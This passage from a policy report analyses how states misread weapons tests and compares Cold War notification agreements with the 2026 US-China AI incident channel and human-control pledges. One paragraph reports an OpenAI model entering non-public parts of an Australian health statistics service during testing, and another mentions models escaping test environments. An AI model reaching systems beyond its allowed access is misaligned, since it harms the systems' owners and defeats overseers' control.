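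| Cha and colleagues | Relations before, during and after exercises, 2005–2016 | Exercises made no difference, but earlier relations did |
| Bernhardt and Sukin | North Korean words and actions in response to exercises | Exercises provoke threats and tests |

The studies may disagree partly because they address different questions. A weekly count can show whether North Korea is more hostile than usual, but bringing a planned launch forward by ten days hardly changes the total. A study of totals can therefore easily miss the mixed case, a routine test held on a convenient date. *Why Does North Korea Engage in Provocations?* makes a similar distinction. It accepts that North Korea may test missiles mainly to improve them, but points out that this does not explain the timing of the tests.

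Simple percentages can mislead here. The South Korean research institute KINU calculated that about 58 per cent of North Korean activities took place during or before joint exercises. By the dates Cha and colleagues give, the spring and autumn exercises together last about 57 days, or 16 per cent of the year. If "before" means the month before each exercise, the period covers about a third of the year, and 58 per cent is well above chance. If it means two months, the period covers nearly half the year, and 58 per cent is not far from chance. North Korea's forces also have their own training season in winter and early spring, which would put some launches near the March exercises anyway.

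The same caution applies to tests near elections. An article from the Modern War Institute describes North Korea's ninth test of the year, in the last week of a South Korean election campaign, as too well timed to be coincidence. But if nine tests were spread at random over 22 weeks, the chance of at least one falling in any given week would be about one in three. The article's better argument is that such overlaps have recurred over more than a decade.

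Analysts also have many dates to choose from. Peace Science Digest describes a study that compared North Korean provocations with possible triggers, including holidays, diplomatic initiatives, American visits and military exercises. The longer the list, the more likely any test is to fall close to something on it. Careful researchers have to fix the list and how many days count as close before they look at the tests.

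A researcher could do the same for China and the United States without secret information. They could list every public test, release and official video of military AI over several years, then check whether these cluster around summits, arms sales to Taiwan and elections more than expected by chance. The hard part would be including the demonstrations that nobody noticed at the time.

The date of a weapons test is seldom enough to show that it was meant as a signal, as a recent North Korean case illustrates. On 3 July 2026 Kim Jong Un watched the destroyer Kang Kon test a cruise missile, guns and electronic warfare equipment, according to CSIS's *North Korean Provocations* database. The next day was American Independence Day, the date of North Korean launches in 2006 and 2009. State media said the tests were meant to confirm that the ship could use its weapons in combat, which any navy would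 want to know about a new destroyer. The ship's trial schedule from that spring would be much better evidence of intent than the date.

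## Measures to prevent misreading: notification, hotlines and verification

An analyst would learn more from a new destroyer's trial schedule than from the date of one launch, and governments sometimes share that kind of information with a rival. Hotlines and advance notice of tests are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals easier to understand without limiting their arms. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on several such measures after the Cuban missile crisis, and experience with them gives a fair idea of which misreadings they prevent. The United States and China have only begun to agree on measures for AI.

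### Accidents, ships and missile launches

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, using a teleprinter link. It proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it. He used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier why he had sent them, so Soviet officers did not have to guess whether the United States was joining the war.

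In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. They also promised to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. The second promise is well designed because it requires the government that sees something it can't explain to report it, instead of waiting for the other to come forward.

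There is little public evidence of how often the United States or the Soviet Union notified the other of an accident under their 1971 agreement, and nobody can know how many accidents would have become crises without a notification. Soviet behaviour varied with the kind of accident. In April 1986 Moscow said nothing for two days about the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, which the agreement did not cover because no weapon was involved. When a fire broke out on a Soviet missile submarine near Bermuda that October, Mikhail Gorbachev quickly told President Reagan that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion.

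Of these measures, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea has the strongest evidence of having changed behaviour. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly cut across each other's paths, aimed guns at each other and sometimes collided. Under the agreement they had to keep their distance from each other's formations, stop simulating attacks on each other, and signal their manoeuvres. They also generally had to give three to five days' notice of activities that might endanger ships or aircraft. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. American naval officials reported far fewer dangerous encounters afterwards, though relations were also improving at the time, which may explain part of the fall.

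Rules of this kind do little to prevent deliberate collisions. In February 1988, two Soviet ships bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed. The Soviet captains had warned the Americans first, and neither side thought the collisions were accidental.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of missile launches. They had just opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which exchange written messages in set formats around the clock. Each side now gives at least 24 hours' notice of every strategic ballistic missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. A notice remains valid for four days, so a short weather delay doesn't invalidate it. The notice still has to reach the radar operators. In 1995, Norway's notice of a research rocket launch did not reach Russia's.

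The arrangement has outlasted much of the diplomacy around it. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear forces, but said it would keep announcing launches. The treaty expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

Moscow used the same channel in November 2024 to warn the United States about half an hour before it fired a new type of intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The strike was plainly a message to Western governments, and President Putin explained it on television that evening. He presumably wanted to frighten them without making their radar crews think a nuclear attack had begun. A state that receives notice of a launch therefore cannot assume that the launch is routine.

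### The Hague Code and a Chinese missile

The Hague Code of Conduct, which began with 93 member countries in November 2002, extended launch notification beyond the two superpowers. Its members, now more than 140, promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets and to describe their programmes once a year. The code is not legally binding, has no inspectors and does not cover cruise missiles or drones. The United States, a founding member, did not promise regular notices until 2010. China, Iran and North Korea have never joined.

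China and Russia have notified each other of launches under an agreement signed in 2009, and India and Pakistan agreed to announce ballistic missile tests in 2005. The India-Pakistan agreement did not cover the cruise missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022. The two armies had a hotline, but according to press reports India did not use it to warn Pakistan.

On 25 September 2024 China fired an intercontinental missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific, its first such test there since 1980. The defence ministry called it routine annual training, not aimed at any country, and said China had told the countries concerned in advance. The Pentagon confirmed that it had received some notice, which it welcomed as a way to avoid misperception. Japan's government said it had received only a warning about falling space debris, and Kiribati, a Pacific island state, complained that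 it had not been notified.

Because of the notice, American officers did not have to wonder whether an attack was under way, but they could not tell from it whether the test was a signal. The PLA normally tests its long-range missiles within China and had not tested one over the Pacific for 44 years, so "routine annual training" is an odd description. But the PLA may well have needed a full-range flight for technical reasons, and a test of a weapon that can reach the United States will look like a message whatever its purpose.

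### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have had a presidential hotline since 1998 and a link between their defence ministries since 2008, but Beijing has several times declined to talk during a crisis. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Jiang Zemin refused Clinton's calls for a week. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, forcing it to land on the Chinese island of Hainan, and for hours American diplomats could not get officials in Beijing to answer the phone. In February 2023, minutes after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers, and China refused.

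The hotlines between Washington and Beijing have worked in past crises, but Chinese officials have not always taken the calls. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, China's defence ministry said it had declined a call because the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Chinese officials have also compared crisis arrangements to giving a seat belt to a speeding driver, because they think American ships and aircraft should not be operating so close to China at all. An official in a strict hierarchy may also be unwilling to take a call before the leadership has decided what to say. Washington added to the difficulty by keeping sanctions on Li Shangfu after he became defence minister in 2023, which Beijing gave as a reason for refusing to let him meet his American counterpart.

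In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack, partly because of American exercises in the South China Sea. General Mark Milley telephoned General Li Zuocheng, who took the call, and assured him that no attack was coming. This went better than the calls of 1999, 2001 and 2023. It offered Li information he wanted, whereas those calls came when Beijing was angry or had something to explain. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that Beijing will use an AI channel more readily to receive reassurance than to answer a complaint.

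### Proposals for AI, and a promise about nuclear weapons

Much of the later discussion starts from *AI and International Stability*, which Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre published for the Center for a New American Security in 2021. They proposed an agreement on incidents between autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. They also suggested that armed forces could mark how autonomous a vehicle is, keep autonomous weapons out of agreed areas, and publicly stress the importance of testing. Finally, they proposed strict human control over nuclear launch decisions and a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms.

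Marking would address a problem from RAND's war game, in which players tried to signal resolve by changing a software setting that no real opponent could see. The mark could be a light, a radio signal or a distinctive way of manoeuvring. A mark is easy to fake, but a captain has little reason to lie about whether a boat will avoid a collision by itself, and more reason to lie about whether it will shoot.

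The proposal on nuclear weapons got furthest. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This pledge is narrower than the one the United States made in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, which promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to informing or carrying out such a decision. The joint pledge does not cover the information behind the decision, so a president could keep it while acting on a warning that no person had checked.

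### The channel agreed in September 2026

In September 2026, on the weekend before Xi's visit to the White House, American officials proposed a way for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The proposal came days after reports of the AI-assisted error over the Chinese ship, as TechSpot noted in *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026).

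*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts. The White House said the countries had "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which would next meet by November, and had agreed to set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". In the Chinese text, the countries agreed to establish an AI Dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for "AI incidents". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text does not use it.

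The different names could matter. If "super intelligence" is only President Trump's word for AI, the texts agree. If American officials later decide it means the most advanced systems, they may think an accident with an ordinary drone falls outside the channel, while Beijing expects a call. The two governments have had this trouble before. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* states in its subtitle that they do not define strategic stability the same way.

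On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing models and create a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But two days before the summit in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. China's public summary also left out the testing of models before release, which Bessent had put on the agenda.

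The arrangement of 1988 shows how much is missing:

| | Missile launch notices, 1988 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends the message | A permanent centre in each capital | Not announced |
| What triggers it | Every launch of a strategic ballistic missile | A "serious" incident, which nobody has defined |
| When | At least 24 hours before | "Swiftly", after the event |
| What it contains | Date, launch area and impact area | Not announced |
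| How the other side can check | Satellites and radar see the launch | No agreed method |

In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria for what counts as an incident and how to respond, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Three incidents from 2026 show how hard these criteria would be to write.

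In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during internal training and evaluation. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. China was not involved, so a strict reading of a notification rule would require no message to Beijing. But Chinese officials would want to know that American models sometimes reach outside systems during testing, because the next system might be Chinese. The July break-in at Hugging Face raises the same question about notification.

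The incident with the Chinese ship is harder still, because until the last moment nobody in charge knew that a chatbot had made the claim. They would not have known to use a channel for AI incidents. The 1971 agreement avoids this problem because it requires a message when an unidentified object appears on radar, whatever turns out to have caused it. An AI agreement could similarly require a call before either side uses force over an unconfirmed claim about the other, whether the claim came from a person or a machine.

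Another gap is that the published texts do not mention companies. A company will usually learn that its model has escaped its test environment before any government does, and a government can pass on only what the company has told it. American and Chinese security experts have called separately for a military hotline, so that neither side mistakes accidental or unauthorised AI activity for an attack, but as of September neither government had publicly endorsed the idea.

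### What followed at Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If his account is accurate, the agreement goes well beyond the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons.

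But Bessent's sentence contains two different promises. One covers any military decision, which would rule out many air-defence systems that already fire automatically when missiles are seconds away. The other covers only major actions, and he did not say what makes an action major. It is also unclear what involvement means, since the word covers both an officer who approves a computer's list of a thousand targets at once and one who spends an hour on each.

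Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay in control of military AI, but their governments released no joint statement or text on AI (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and Xi of keeping AI under human control. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

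The summit did produce one text, which Russia also joined. In it, Trump, Xi and Putin repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces the declaration, which has four short points and does not mention AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that it also sets no timetable. Still, Trump said that China had agreed for the first time to three-way talks of this kind. These talks may be the natural place to discuss launch notices, which China exchanges with Russia but not with the United States.

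Observers in Beijing also had to interpret other American actions. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and after describing the agreement, Bessent warned of "dangerous" Chinese models. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects actions to count for more than words when they conflict. If so, Beijing probably learned more about American intentions from the chip restrictions than from the pledge. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

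### Confidence without verification

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the political scientist Erica Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel should not be judged as arms control. They would not slow either country's AI or change the balance of power, and they would include no means of enforcement or verification. Their purpose is to reduce opacity and help rivals communicate, which could lower the risk of inadvertent escalation. This is a sensible standard, since missile launch notices were worth having even though they did not reduce the number of missiles.

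She also writes that the two governments might use such measures because both worry about AI in decisions about nuclear weapons. In 2021 China published a position paper warning that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation". But the governments might disagree about the measures, because Chinese leaders also see AI as a possible threat to Communist Party rule. For them a serious incident might include an American chatbot that spreads political criticism in China, which Washington would never accept as a reason for an alert.

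On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, in a Prime Minister's Office statement titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

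Incident disclosure is the part of a G20 compact most likely to reduce misreading. The G20 includes Australia, which would have had a strong interest in hearing about the model in its health statistics, as well as India, Japan, Russia and South Korea. A bilateral channel between the United States and China leaves all of them to guess. But a compact among so many governments will probably be vaguer than a bilateral one, and the more countries receive an alert, the less a government will want to put in it. A broad principle of disclosure and a detailed American-Chinese procedure would work better together than either alone.

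### Which measure helps with which reading

Each of these measures helps an observer with a different reading of a demonstration.

| Reading | Measure that helps | What the observer learns | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine test | Notice of every test of a given type | When the rival planned the test, and how often it holds them | A hostile state can announce a false exercise |
| Accidental disclosure | A channel with permanent staff | That the owner did not intend it, and what the owner is doing about it | The owner may not know yet, or may not want to admit it |
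| Deliberate signal | Commitments that are costly to break | Whether the sender means it | Outsiders can rarely see whether software complies |

Notifying others of every trial also helps them interpret later ones, because it shows how often trials happen. In the swarm video example, the observer's conclusion depended on how often such videos appeared anyway. Suppose a rival announces 40 swarm trials a year, on dates unrelated to diplomacy. The chance that at least one falls during a given five-day summit is about 42 per cent, so an analyst who knows this will not read much into a trial held during the summit.

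A day's notice is enough to keep a radar crew from panicking, but it can't show that the tester scheduled the test before the diplomats set their own date. Two months' notice can, and it also lets observers see when a routine test is moved to a convenient day.

After an accident, notifying a rival quickly matters more than giving it a detailed account. In 2022, India admitted that it had accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. The admission was easy to believe because it was embarrassing, but it came two days after the launch. An AI agent could do much more in that time than one stray missile.

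Signals are the hardest measure to make credible, because a pledge to keep people in control of weapons is easy to make and outsiders can't see anyone break it. Publishing the rules that bind a state's officers helps a little, since soldiers, journalists and legislators can then notice violations. This works better in the United States than in China, where such people have less freedom to object. For a broken pledge to carry consequences in both countries, each side would need some way to check the other's weapons.

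### Making military AI recognisable

Verification is easiest when a weapon has a physical property that nobody can hide. Fujimoto and Benz cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. AI has no equivalent property, and although researchers are learning to interpret what happens inside a model, their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

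Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the RAND volume, think the deeper problem is that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look almost identical and the technology runs through a country's whole economy and armed forces. Because the uses look so similar, an inspector must look closely, and because the technology is so widespread, a close look exposes far too much. Nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about the host's army, but an inspector who examined a country's AI models, data and software might learn its military weaknesses and its companies' secrets.

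They therefore propose that governments stop trying to limit AI and instead make its military uses recognisable. They cite rockets as a precedent. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. The armed forces then moved missiles into underground silos so that they would survive an attack, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. By the 1970s satellites could distinguish the two, although nobody had made these changes to help inspectors.

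Governments could deliberately make military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI. Military systems might carry a cryptographic mark, run on special chips or isolated networks, or record their reasoning in a form that people can audit. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that two powers could enforce this alone, because too many countries and companies have the technology. They suggest a cartel of leading states and firms that would share military AI only with those who accept its standards. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. Trump's remark in November that "there really is no third place" in AI suggests that he would prefer an arrangement between two powers.

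The weakness of marking military systems is that an unmarked system may still be military. A state that wanted to cheat would leave the mark off, and an inspector would have to search civilian systems to find out, which is the intrusion the scheme was meant to avoid. Special hardware is better because a buyer can't remove it with a software update, but an army can also run a model on ordinary chips. Marks would work best on weapons that other countries can watch, such as drones and ships, and worst on software that recommends targets.

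Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their plan depends on cheating not giving a country a large or lasting advantage, and on the rules not exposing companies' private information. They also expected in 2025 that breakthroughs would stay fairly public, because companies profit from announcing them. That expectation looks less safe after a year in which American companies withheld their strongest models and the methods behind their discoveries in cryptography. If more of the best work goes unannounced, cheating could stay hidden for longer, and a cartel becomes harder to hold together.

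### Secrets, cover and one-sided definitions

Armed forces often resist notice because it reveals secrets. A rival that knows the time and place of a test can send ships and aircraft to record it. For missiles, notice reveals little, since radar and satellites would detect the launch anyway and the 1988 notices do not describe the payload. The same is true of a drone swarm over an open range. A test inside a data centre is different, because nobody abroad would know about it without the notice. The encryption warning of December 2026 gave away a secret in this way. Notice therefore makes most sense for tests that outsiders are likely to see anyway, which are also the ones they might misread. Mueller adds that openness may calm a rival but also make it better at attacking.

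A state can also use notice as cover. In January 2022 Russia and Belarus announced joint exercises that would end on 20 February. On that day Belarus said they would continue, and on the 24th Russian troops who had taken part invaded Ukraine. An announcement by itself is weak evidence of intent, because an honest state and an attacker would both make it. But this one included an end date that everyone could check. American officials had already concluded from other evidence, such as troop and supply movements, that an invasion was likely, and the missed date supported that conclusion. A more detailed notice gives other states more claims to check. Without any notice, Russia's neighbours would have had less evidence.

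The danger most specific to AI is that each government will count only the other's actions as incidents. Washington could use the channel to complain about Chinese companies copying American models or about Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, and Beijing could use it to complain about American coding tools that it considers insecure. Both already make such accusations in public, and if these filled the channel, calls would soon go unanswered, as they did in 1999 and 2023.

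The definition could instead describe an event that either side might suffer or cause, without assigning blame. For example, it could cover any case in which a model acts on computers abroad without its owner's permission, or a weapon fires or crosses a border without an order. The navies did something similar in 1972, when they agreed on how ships should behave near each other without first settling who had the right to be there. Kyle Chan, quoted in EconoTimes, expects cooperation on AI to begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. The two governments could start by reviewing incidents that are already public, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and comparing whether each would have wanted a call.
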